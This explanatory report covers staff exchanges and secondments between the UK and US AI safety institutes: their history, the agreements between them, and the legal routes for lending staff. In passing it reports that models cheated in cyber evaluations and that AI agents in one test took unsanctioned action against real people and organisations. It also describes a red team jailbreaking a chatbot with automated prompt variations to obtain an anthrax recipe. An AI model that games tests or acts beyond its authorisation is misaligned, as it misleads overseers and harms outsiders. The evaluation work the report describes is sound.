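# Staff exchanges and secondments between the UK and US AI safety institutes

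## What are the two institutes, and what does lending staff between them mean?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies whose scientists test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The two governments founded them in November 2023. On 1 April 2024 the governments signed a non-binding memorandum on working together. AISI announced it the next day as a deal to test models jointly, share research and model access, and "enable expert talent transfers". In such a transfer, a scientist at one institute would work at the other for a time and then return.

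The two institutes do similar work but differ greatly in funding and stability, which partly determines how easily they can lend each other staff.

### The UK institute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the British government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name and shifted the institute's emphasis to national security threats and crime. The research programme is still broader than the new name implies. Its listed subjects include cyber misuse, but also whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how people can keep control of them if they don't, and how they influence human opinion. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the department is in effect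 the lender when the institute lends staff.

AISI's technical team had a little over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100, not counting policy and operations staff. The institute receives £66 million a year. Its main office is in central London, and staff can also work from government offices in six other places, including Edinburgh and Bristol. In May 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work closely with its US counterpart, but the locations it now offers to recruits are all in Britain.

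The institute's leadership changed in 2026. In June its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote to the new prime minister as directors (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving is no longer chief scientist. In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the job of research director (AISI, *Current openings at AI Security Institute*).

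### The US institute

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the change and described the renamed institute as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

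The first of its present tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is to act as industry's main point of contact in the US government. It also makes voluntary testing agreements with AI developers, leads "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign systems. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A British civil servant on loan there would be helping a body with that duty, which could become awkward if the UK decided to regulate the same companies.

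The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, which would still make the UK institute's budget roughly six times as large. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in statute, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST gives no staff number on the centre's page. The centre has offices in San Francisco and Washington. *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) describes three ways it brings in experts: ordinary federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. Because the centre is so small, it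 has more to gain from borrowing a specialist than the UK institute does, but it would also find it harder to manage without one of its own.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. According to the same report, Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. Anyone in London who wanted to arrange a staff loan in late 2026 might therefore have needed agreement from NIST, the Department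 of Commerce and the White House, without knowing which of them could make the final decision.

The Associated Press also reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd had made the same complaint in a June letter, described in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). That overstates it, because the centre published a joint assessment with the UK institute in July, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps a person do something harmful. But the centre's three 2026 assessments of named models on NIST's site all cover Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

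### What their technical staff do

In the July assessment, the two institutes assessed how good Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at cyberattack. Moonshot was about to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes what the institutes did.

One test used a cyber range, a simulated network that specialists build with deliberate weaknesses. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 access to the network and let it make ten attempts on its own, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average and completed all 32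 steps once. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

A second test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The hardest goal is to make the browser run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Running the tests is easier than setting them up and interpreting the results. The teams had to choose a token limit, which matters because the UK institute has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears and even how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. They also had to get the American models' safeguards switched off, because when a model refuses to attack a network, the teams learn little about whether it could. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run, so its overall score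 rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The institutes also had to word the one complete success on the range carefully, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in.

Evaluators must also check that a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score as well as one that did the work, so evaluators have to read the transcripts to tell them apart, and the transcript of a long task is enormous. Software can help search it, but a person who knows the task has to decide whether an odd move was ingenuity or cheating.

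Staff also need to contain the AI agents they test, because a badly set up test can cause the harm it is meant to measure. The UK institute disclosed that during a supposedly routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents there took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why the model concerned, Mythos 5, had pursued an attack through the software supply chain.

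Red-teaming, in which staff act as attackers and try to persuade or trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, requires a different skill. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes four of the UK institute's experts doing this in front of a reporter. The experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated variations of the request until it produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

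So the work requires people who understand how language models behave and who also know network security, microbiology, or the statistics of measurement. Few people know two of these fields well. AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more. Below senior level, the UK institute pays at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions. Newcomers also have no settled manual to learn from. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

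### Five ways to share a person's skill

The lightest form of exchange is a short visit, in which the visitor can explain and advise but goes home before doing much of the host's work. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Meetings of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which both institutes belong, serve a similar purpose on a larger scale. The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026.

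Remote help lasts longer and costs less. The expert stays at their own institute and joins calls, reviews code or runs part of a test on its computers. Two teams can run an entire joint evaluation this way. Remote help works less well when the material can't leave the host's building or network, and the eight-hour time difference between London and San Francisco leaves little overlap in the working day.

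In a secondment, a person moves to the host body and works under its day-to-day direction, while the home body remains the employer and expects them back. The US federal government calls a similar arrangement a "detail", though American officials use the term mostly for moves within their own government. The UK institute, AISI, says on its careers page that benefits may differ for staff on secondment, so it already has such staff or at least provides for them.

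An exchange is two secondments in opposite directions, either at the same time or one after the other. Neither institute ends up a person short, so an exchange is easier to defend to a finance department. But each secondment has to satisfy both countries' rules, which differ. If the American secondment stalls, the British one may stall too.

Last, the expert can resign and take a job with the other government. The home institute then loses the expert for good and has no claim on them afterwards. Direct recruitment has worked from the US to the UK. Xander Davies, an American who leads the UK institute's red team, went there after Harvard instead of going to a technology company in San Francisco. His case shows that an American can do this work in London, but not whether the US government could lend someone to do it.

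### What a person carries with them

The UK institute publishes much of what it knows. It released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024, and has since added tools for reading transcripts and for deciding when a test has run long enough. In June 2026 it published parts of its internal engineering playbook. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. The US institute can download all this without borrowing staff.

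The institutes lend staff partly to share practical know-how that is hard to write down. Inspect will run a test with whatever token limit the user sets, so the user has to know how to choose a suitable one. Staff learn to recognise when a model stuck at step 11 has run into a broken tool, rather than the end of its ability, by watching many models get stuck. Judgement is even harder to write down because it concerns cases the manual didn't foresee, such as whether to halt a run when an agent does something strange, or whether one success in ten justifies a warning to ministers.

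Secondments also build trust. The UK institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times, so its published reports are incomplete. Someone who has spent six months working at the other institute knows what to ask for and whom to call, and the two sides know how far to rely on each other's answers. But this trust is between individuals, so both institutes probably have less of it since the departures of 2026.

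Nobody appears to have compared a team that borrowed an evaluator with one that had only the software, so the case for borrowing people is inferred from the nature of the work. That case weakens a little with each tool the institutes release. It seems strongest for new kinds of test and urgent ones, where no one has had time to build what evaluators have learned into software.

### The five permissions

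A loan in either direction needs five things, and no single person or office can grant them all.

1. Legal authority: some law or established power must let a government pay its employee to work for another country, and goodwill between two directors can't replace it.
2. Acceptable nationality: a host with full power to take in foreign officials may still reserve a particular post for its own citizens.
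3. Security clearance: this depends on checks into a person's past as well as on their passport, so the UK institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work and yet find that a recruit has lived in Britain too briefly for vetting.
4. Access to the models: an AI company decides who may test its unreleased systems, because both institutes rely on voluntary agreements, and a government clearance doesn't bind the company.
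5. Terms of employment: an expert who has the other four still needs to know who will pay them, who will manage them and who is liable if something goes wrong.

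## What did the governments agree on staff exchanges, and did any take place?

In April 2024 the two governments agreed to look into staff exchanges between the institutes. In September 2025 they used stronger language, listing "exchanging talent" among the things they intended to do, but the US suspended that agreement three months later. There is no known public record of anyone moving from one institute to the other under either agreement. The institutes have tested several AI models together, which they could do without exchanging staff.

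### The wording of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. The next day the UK government published a short note about it, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The note summarises the memorandum's "key elements", so the signed text may contain more.

The note lists five things the institutes intend to do. Four are to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on technical research, and share information. The other is to "explore personnel exchanges between their respective institutes", and it is the only item that begins with "explore".

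The press announcements used stronger wording. A line under the headline of the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* mentioned developing shared capabilities through "expert personnel exchanges", as if the exchanges were settled. Further down, the announcement mentioned only "exploring personnel exchanges", which matches the British note. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* used the strongest wording, describing an agreement to "enable expert talent transfers".

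Enabling something is a stronger commitment than exploring it, because it suggests that someone will remove the obstacles. But AISI also worded the rest of that sentence in its notice loosely. It wrote that the institutes had agreed to "share model access", whereas the published summary mentions only sharing information, and only as far as national laws and contracts allow. So the phrase about talent transfers is probably a press officer's overstatement rather than a sign of a stronger clause in the memorandum.

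Donelan's written statement to Parliament is a better guide to what the governments agreed, since ministers have to correct the record if they mislead Parliament. In the statement, dated 16 April (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024), Donelan returned to the phrase "explore personnel exchanges".

By then the stronger version had appeared outside government. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) wrote that the agreement would include "the exchange of expertise through researcher secondments". TIME kept closer to the official text and reported that the institutes "will look to exchange employees".

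Donelan also said that the partnership would let the Americans "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute, because the British one was already running. She seems to have expected the British to provide most of the help at first. A one-way secondment would have been more suitable than an exchange, since the US institute had few people to send back. It was still appointing the managers who would have looked after a British visitor.

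### What a non-binding text requires

Governments sign memorandums of understanding to record a plan without making a treaty. They write that they "intend" to do things, and no court can enforce those intentions. The pressure to deliver is political, because a government that ignores its own memorandum may annoy its partner or look foolish at home.

That pressure works only if people can tell whether the government has delivered. They can tell with the joint test, because the institutes either test a public model together or they don't. The commitment to explore staff exchanges can't be checked that way, because two officials could meet it by discussing exchanges on one call and then dropping the idea.

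The published summary also gives no number of posts, length of stay, budget or deadline. So no team leader has to release any staff by a particular date, and an institute that wants to lend an evaluator has to pay for it with money meant for something else. That would be harder for the US institute, which has a much smaller budget.

A non-binding text can be more specific than this. Australia and Canada signed one in March 2026, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in full as *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). It lists as a possible area of cooperation to "facilitate exchanges of talent", including between the two countries' AI safety institutes. It creates no legal obligations and provides no money, and each country pays its own costs. But the two departments agreed to name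 the officials in charge within 30 days of the memorandum taking effect and to write a joint workplan within 180 days, so the workplan is due around the start of September 2026. Members of either parliament can ask whether the plan exists and whether it includes any exchanges.

The Australia–Canada text doesn't authorise the two sides to share classified information, so an Australian on loan to the Canadian institute would need a further arrangement before seeing any. The UK and US may have settled such details privately, in the unpublished part of their memorandum or in later letters.

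An official who wants to arrange a secondment can still use the 2024 memorandum to show the lawyers and the finance team that two cabinet-level politicians asked for the idea to be explored. That may be enough to get a meeting, but the memorandum gives the official no legal power to send anyone.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Different governments in both countries made the stronger promise in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the UK and US signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*.

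The institutes appear in the last item of a list of AI projects. The governments intend to advance the partnership between them by working on measurement and standards, improving their understanding of the most advanced models, and "exchanging talent between the Institutes". The wording on exchanges no longer includes "explore". The drafters did write "exploring opportunities" two items before the end of the same list, about building secure AI infrastructure or something close to that, so they could have marked the exchanges as tentative too. The White House announcement, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, also presents the exchange of talent as part of what the deal does.

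But the deal is legally no stronger than the 2024 memorandum. The governments wrote that it creates no binding obligations and that nothing in it "commits the participants to the expenditure of funds". They set no number of exchanges and no date for the first one.

The deal provides for follow-up, which the 2024 summary doesn't. Ministers were to set up a working group within six months, and the two sides were to hold formal talks on progress within twelve months and every year after that. Both periods start when the deal "becomes operative", which depends on "substantive progress" in carrying out a separate trade agreement from May 2025, the Economic Prosperity Deal. The plan to exchange AI evaluators therefore depended on progress on trade.

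In mid-December 2025, officials confirmed that the US had suspended the technology deal, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The British side said this came after the Americans pushed for concessions outside the technology partnership. The disputes included rules on food safety, farm products and industrial goods. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) adds digital taxes and online safety regulation. None of these disputes was about the AI institutes. Even if the deal had taken effect on the day of signing, the ministers' working group wouldn't have been due until March 2026, so the suspension came before anyone had to report on exchanges.

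Talks restarted in February 2026. According to Kirkwood, the deal was still only partly revived by late October, and the two sides were still stuck on online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% British tax on what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from UK users. It is unclear whether the revived part of the deal covers the institutes.

The suspension probably matters less for staff exchanges than it first appears. The governments had agreed in the deal that it wouldn't affect their existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum stayed in place. In March 2026 the government whip Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that AISI "has agreements in place" with its US counterpart (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institutes then published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, while the trade dispute was still open,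 so the dispute alone doesn't explain why no exchange is on record. They had also had more than 17 months to arrange one before the deal was signed.

Politics can still disrupt a plan at short notice. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had apparently reversed course by mid-October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

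### What the UK promised Canada and Australia

Seven weeks after the US memorandum, the UK announced a similar partnership with Canada, with much firmer wording on staff. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) states that the two countries "will put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". On the web page introducing the text, the government called this "a new secondments initiative".

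The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published on the same day as the Canadian announcement, also describes the two partnerships differently. It says the American agreement is about working "interoperably", while the Canadian one is meant to "enable secondment routes". British officials were evidently willing to promise secondments to Canada but did not promise them to the US. Part of the reason may be that the promise to Canada required no immediate action, since Canada had not yet announced the details of its institute and there was nowhere to send anyone.

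The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share more information, including sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. The plan for staff is now "exploring staff exchanges", although almost two and a half years earlier the governments had planned to put measures in place. If British and Canadian evaluators had been on exchanges since 2024, officials would probably have said so in an announcement about building on the earlier partnership. The most likely explanation is that the secondments initiative produced little or nothing.

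This is useful but indirect evidence about the US. The promise to Canada seems to have stalled even though it was stronger than the American one and involved no suspended trade deal.

The UK and Australian governments described their agreement differently. They signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026, and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says it will "open the door to staff exchanges between the two institutes". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists the aims as sharing information and expertise, doing joint research and supporting the international network of institutes, but doesn't mention staff exchanges. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time and may not have wanted to publicise a scheme that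 could take people away from it. The Australians may also have thought the clause too minor to list.

### The search for a secondee

If someone had spent six months at the other institute, a minister might have mentioned it in Parliament, the host institute might have written about it, or the person might list it in a biography.

In March 2026, Lloyd answered a question from a member of the House of Lords about what the government was doing to strengthen AISI's "capacity, resources and global partnerships". Lloyd cited AISI's agreements with the US and Singapore, its work with security partners and its role as coordinator of the international network, but did not mention staff on loan in either direction, although an exchange with the Americans would have been an obvious example.

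AISI's own posts don't report an exchange either. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists nearly a hundred posts, from February 2024 to October 2026. Several announce partnerships, including one with the AI voice company ElevenLabs, and in another Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist, explained why he had joined. Only the April 2024 notice mentions moving staff between the UK and US institutes, and the "expert talent transfers" it describes were still a plan. No later title or summary reports that anyone moved. This is some evidence that no American was seconded to AISI, because an institute that posts about its partners and recruits would probably have announced the first one.

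AISI's review of 2024, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, also doesn't mention staff exchanges in its passage on the US agreement. That passage describes joint tests and work on classifying and managing risks. The review was published seven months after the memorandum, which is early for a secondment to have started, but the passage doesn't mention one in preparation either.

Biographies are less informative, because the institutes would more likely have lent an evaluator than a senior leader, and evaluators seldom have official biographies. The UK government's *Adam Beaumont* mentions advice on security and defence policy "in both Whitehall and Washington", but the career it describes is in national security and it lists no posting at the US institute. According to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, Burnikell has held a series of leadership jobs at AISI since 2023.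 The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists five senior appointments, none of them a secondment from the UK. One of the five, Mark Latonero, became head of international engagement, so the US institute did have someone who could have taken up the idea of exchanges.

NIST doesn't list exchanges with allied governments among the routes into CAISI, but it gives those routes only as examples, so the omission proves little. A British scientist could also come as a guest researcher, and a search for "exchange" would then miss them.

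Freedom-of-information requests could settle much of this, at least on the British side. In one known case, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) answered a request about how AISI was choosing guests for a conference in San Francisco and how much public money it would spend on them. The department replied within a week and released part of the information. Nobody appears to have asked how many AISI staff have worked at the US institute, or how many of the US institute's staff have worked at AISI. Such a request would be easy to make, although the department might withhold a figure small enough to identify someone.

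### Why the silence isn't proof

The institutes have previously worked together without publicising it. On 13 November 2024 AISI wrote that it had already carried out "several joint testing exercises with the US government". The first joint test report in its list of posts came out six days later, and only one more followed that year. Unless "several" meant two, at least one exercise was never publicly reported, and one person's secondment could have gone unreported too.

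Some of the work is also secret. Lloyd told the Lords that AISI works "particularly closely" with the UK's security partners on shared national security matters. A government would have good reason not to announce that it had lent an expert for such work. Even a loan for work that isn't secret might go unmentioned, because departments don't normally issue a press release when a scientist spends three months in another office.

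AISI hasn't always been quick to deal with Parliament. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. This one late reply suggests that MPs can't count on learning quickly about matters as small as a secondment, though it doesn't show that AISI is hiding anything.

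On the other side, both governments had a motive to announce an exchange. They had put the idea in their 2024 press releases, and an American scientist working in London would have been a good way to show that the partnership was working. The wording of the 2025 deal also suggests that exchanges had not yet begun. The drafters tended to say where cooperation already existed. They described an "updated" partnership between the British technology department and the US Department of Energy, and "continuing collaborative activities" to protect research from theft. They used no similar wording for the talent exchange, and that part of the deal reads like a plan for something new.

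A regular exchange programme is unlikely, because several people moving in both directions over two and a half years would probably have left some trace. A single unpublicised secondment is much harder to rule out, and short working visits almost certainly happened. Evidence of even one secondment would help anyone planning another, since it would show that lawyers in both governments had found a way to do it.

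### The joint tests

The institutes have a better record on joint testing than on staff exchanges. In late 2024 they evaluated two models together before the companies released them. AISI published the results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The memorandum had called for at least one joint test on a public model. Within nine months of the memorandum, the institutes had gone further by testing unreleased models, which also requires the company's permission and considerable discretion.

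AISI's summaries describe each of these as a joint evaluation by the two institutes and don't mention any staff moving between them. This kind of work doesn't require staff to move, as long as the company gives both teams remote access to the model. Staff may have flown over for meetings, but as far as the public record shows, the two teams worked in parallel.

AISI's list of posts then includes no joint model test with the US institute for 19 months, until Kimi K3 in July 2026. The gap isn't surprising, because during that time both governments renamed their institutes and a new US administration changed its institute's purpose. For Kimi K3, too, AISI announced a joint evaluation but no movement of staff, and the institutes could again have produced their results by working in parallel.

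These tests may have made exchanges a little harder to justify. A manager who has just seen two teams finish a joint report from their own offices will want to know what a secondment would add. It is hard to measure the practical judgement a visitor brings, but easy to see what a team would lose if a good evaluator left for six months.

### The San Francisco office

AISI also sought closer ties with the Americans by opening an office in San Francisco. It announced the plan on 20 May 2024, saying in the *Fourth progress report* that the office would let it "work hand in glove with the US" and recruit on both sides of the Atlantic. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives similar reasons, including closer collaboration with the US institute. The office was also meant to strengthen ties with AI companies based in the city, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according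 to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office* reported that AISI planned to open the office that summer and recruit a first team of technical staff under a research director. This wasn't a secondment scheme, because the staff would have worked for AISI under an AISI manager. Some might never have worked in London, and anyone who moved from there would have changed workplace without joining the US institute. The office could still have brought some of the same benefits as secondments, since British and American evaluators could have met for an afternoon without an overnight flight and shared a working day.

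It is unclear how far AISI got with its plan for a San Francisco office. In May 2024 it said that it would advertise jobs there "soon", but it now offers new recruits no jobs there. It may still have staff in California but not be hiring more, or it may have given up on the office.

AISI did bring people together in the city for the conference that prompted the freedom-of-information request, held on 21 and 22 November 2024. The international network of institutes had its first meeting there the same week. An evaluator who attended both could have spent several days with American colleagues, but this would have been a work trip rather than a secondment.

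## What legal power lets one government lend an employee to the other?

The US government can probably lend a NIST scientist to the UK institute under a 1948 law on assigning technical specialists to foreign governments, but the State Department would have to authorise it. The UK government appears to need no special law to lend a civil servant to the US government. Hosting is easier for the UK because British departments have a standard exemption for taking in secondees, while American officials have to find a legal basis for accepting work from someone the US government doesn't employ.

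### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 created the best-known American scheme for lending staff. It lets federal agencies temporarily send employees to outside bodies and borrow employees from them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) lists state, local and tribal governments, universities and "other eligible organizations" as possible partners.

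The list doesn't include foreign governments. Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on government employees, defines "State" as an American state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico or a US territory. It limits "other organization" to associations of state and local governments or their officials, nonprofits that advise or do research for governments, and federally funded research centres. AISI is part of a British ministry, so it fits neither definition.

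NIST might try to work around this by lending a scientist to an eligible nonprofit that works with AISI, but AISI's managers would then have no direct authority over the scientist. The Act is more useful for domestic loans. CAISI can use it to borrow an expert from an American university, and perhaps avoid having to ask the UK for one.

### Details to foreign governments

Congress allowed federal agencies to lend employees to other countries in the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, the main US law on foreign aid. Under section 2387 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the head of any federal agency may detail an employee to "any office or position with any foreign government". The employee can't swear allegiance to the other country or accept pay or benefits from it. That wording covers a detail from NIST to the British government.

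The difficulty is the purpose of the loan, because the President must first determine that it furthers the purposes of the Act. Presidents have delegated most of their decisions under the Act to the Secretary of State, through an executive order that President Clinton amended in 1999 (Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementation of the Foreign Affairs Reform and Restructuring Act of 1998* (1999)). According to a copy of the amended order on the website CustomsMobile, the Secretary of Defense can also approve staff loans connected with the Defense Department's work under the Act, after consulting the State Department. The Secretary of Commerce's only delegated task is to tell American companies about investment opportunities in "less developed friendly countries". So the Secretary of Commerce can't make the decision for a NIST employee unless the Secretary of State passes on that power, which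 the order allows.

Testing AI models in London probably doesn't count as foreign assistance. Britain is rich, and its institute has a much bigger budget than the American one. State Department lawyers could reply that the Act covers security assistance as well as development, and that Britain is safer if its evaluators are better at finding models that can break into networks. They could add that Congress wrote "any foreign government" and didn't restrict the section to poor countries. That argument is reasonable, but a cautious lawyer would probably look for a law that fits better.

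The 1961 Act is clear about money. Under section 2390, the US can lend the employee for free or agree that the foreign government will repay some or all of the salary, travel costs and allowances. The repayment goes back into the budget that paid for them, or into a current one for the same purpose. CAISI has a small budget, so it would benefit from being able to spend the British money on a temporary replacement. The foreign government can also pay in advance for agreed uses. Either way, the money has to go from one government to the other, because the employee can't take pay from the British.

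### Assignments of technical specialists

The 1948 law fits AI evaluators better. Under 22 U.S.C. § 1451, the US can assign a government employee to another country that wants someone with "special scientific or other technical or professional qualifications". The loan doesn't have to serve a foreign aid purpose. The employee can work either for the other government or "in cooperation with" it, so the law could also cover an American who works on a joint project in London without joining AISI's staff.

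Britain would have to want the specialist, and NIST, as the employer, would have to approve the loan. The Secretary of State would then have to make or authorise the assignment. The law's text still gives this job to the director of the US Information Agency, but Congress has since abolished that agency and transferred the job to the State Department.

The assignment must also meet one of three conditions:

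- The Secretary of State finds that it is "necessary in the national interest of the United States".
- The foreign government agrees to repay the employee's full pay, travel expenses and allowances.
- The foreign government provides money, property or services in advance.

The second condition looks easiest to meet, because AISI could afford an American scientist's salary and the Secretary of State then wouldn't have to find that a six-month posting was "necessary". But Britain would have to pay the whole cost, whereas under the 1961 law it could pay part or nothing. Section 1451 also refers only to repaying "the United States", so NIST's lawyers would need to check whether the money would return to NIST's own budget.

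Congress limited these assignments to US citizens until 1982, when it extended them to any "person in the employ or service" of the government, so NIST could lend a scientist who isn't American under this law. It is less clear whether NIST could lend a guest researcher, who may still be on a university's payroll. If CAISI's best person for a job is a guest researcher, AISI may have to ask the university instead.

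A US employee lent to Britain can hold an official post in the British government. The U.S. Code's *Acceptance of office under foreign governments of assigned personnel; oath of allegiance* permits this if the home agency thinks the employee needs the post to do the work. The State Department must agree, and the employee gets no extra pay. An evaluator who only runs tests probably wouldn't need one, but someone who had to approve spending for AISI might.

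The law also doesn't authorise loans for work on the organisation, training, operation, development or combat equipment of another country's armed forces. AISI is a civilian body, and checking whether a commercial model can carry out cyberattacks probably doesn't fall under this exclusion. But AISI works closely with Britain's security agencies. If the Ministry of Defence asked it for help with using a model in military operations, AISI would be wise to keep an American secondee off the project.

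There is a legal route for a NIST employee to work in London, although nobody appears to have reported using it to send an AI evaluator. The main practical problem is that the State Department would have to approve the assignment, in addition to the bodies that already oversee CAISI.

### Short trips

NIST could probably send someone to London for a week or two without using either of these laws. The U.S. Code (2024) lists cooperating with "the governments of other nations" on standard practices, codes and specifications among NIST's functions. A scientist who travels to London for a joint test is still doing NIST's work under a NIST manager. The longer the scientist stays and the more they take instructions from AISI, the harder it becomes to call the visit an official trip.

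AISI might offer to pay for the NIST employee's flight. The Department of Commerce's *Leveraging Resources* (2026), legal guidance for the department's staff, allows NIST to accept an outside body's offer to cover an employee's travel, with some restrictions. But NIST can't ask for help paying for travel to a meeting or similar event, so AISI would have to offer without being asked.

### Lending a British civil servant

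Lending an employee is much simpler for the British government. Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments* describes outward secondments as postings to an "external organisation", a term wide enough to include a foreign government.

A UK department seems able to lend an employee without a specific Act of Parliament, because it is deciding where its own employee will work. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives the Minister for the Civil Service a general power to manage civil servants, and departments normally arrange secondments themselves under Cabinet Office rules and guidance. For an AISI evaluator, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would decide. It would have to agree the length of the posting, the duties and the division of costs with the Americans, but it wouldn't need a minister to find that the loan was foreign aid or necessary in the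 national interest.

The department's easiest option would be to keep paying the evaluator and not seek reimbursement. If it wanted the US to share the cost, NIST would need legal authority to pay its share. The Department of Commerce requires a written agreement for any substantive joint work with an outside body. The agreement must identify the legal authority for the work and for any payment made or received.

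### Accepting a British expert in Washington

An American agency can run into legal problems by taking on an evaluator, even for free. Section 1342 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code bars federal officials from accepting "voluntary services" or employing people beyond what the law authorises. Congress limits what agencies do by limiting what they can spend, and an agency with unlimited free workers could get round those limits. Volunteers might also demand pay later, leaving Congress with a bill it hadn't approved.

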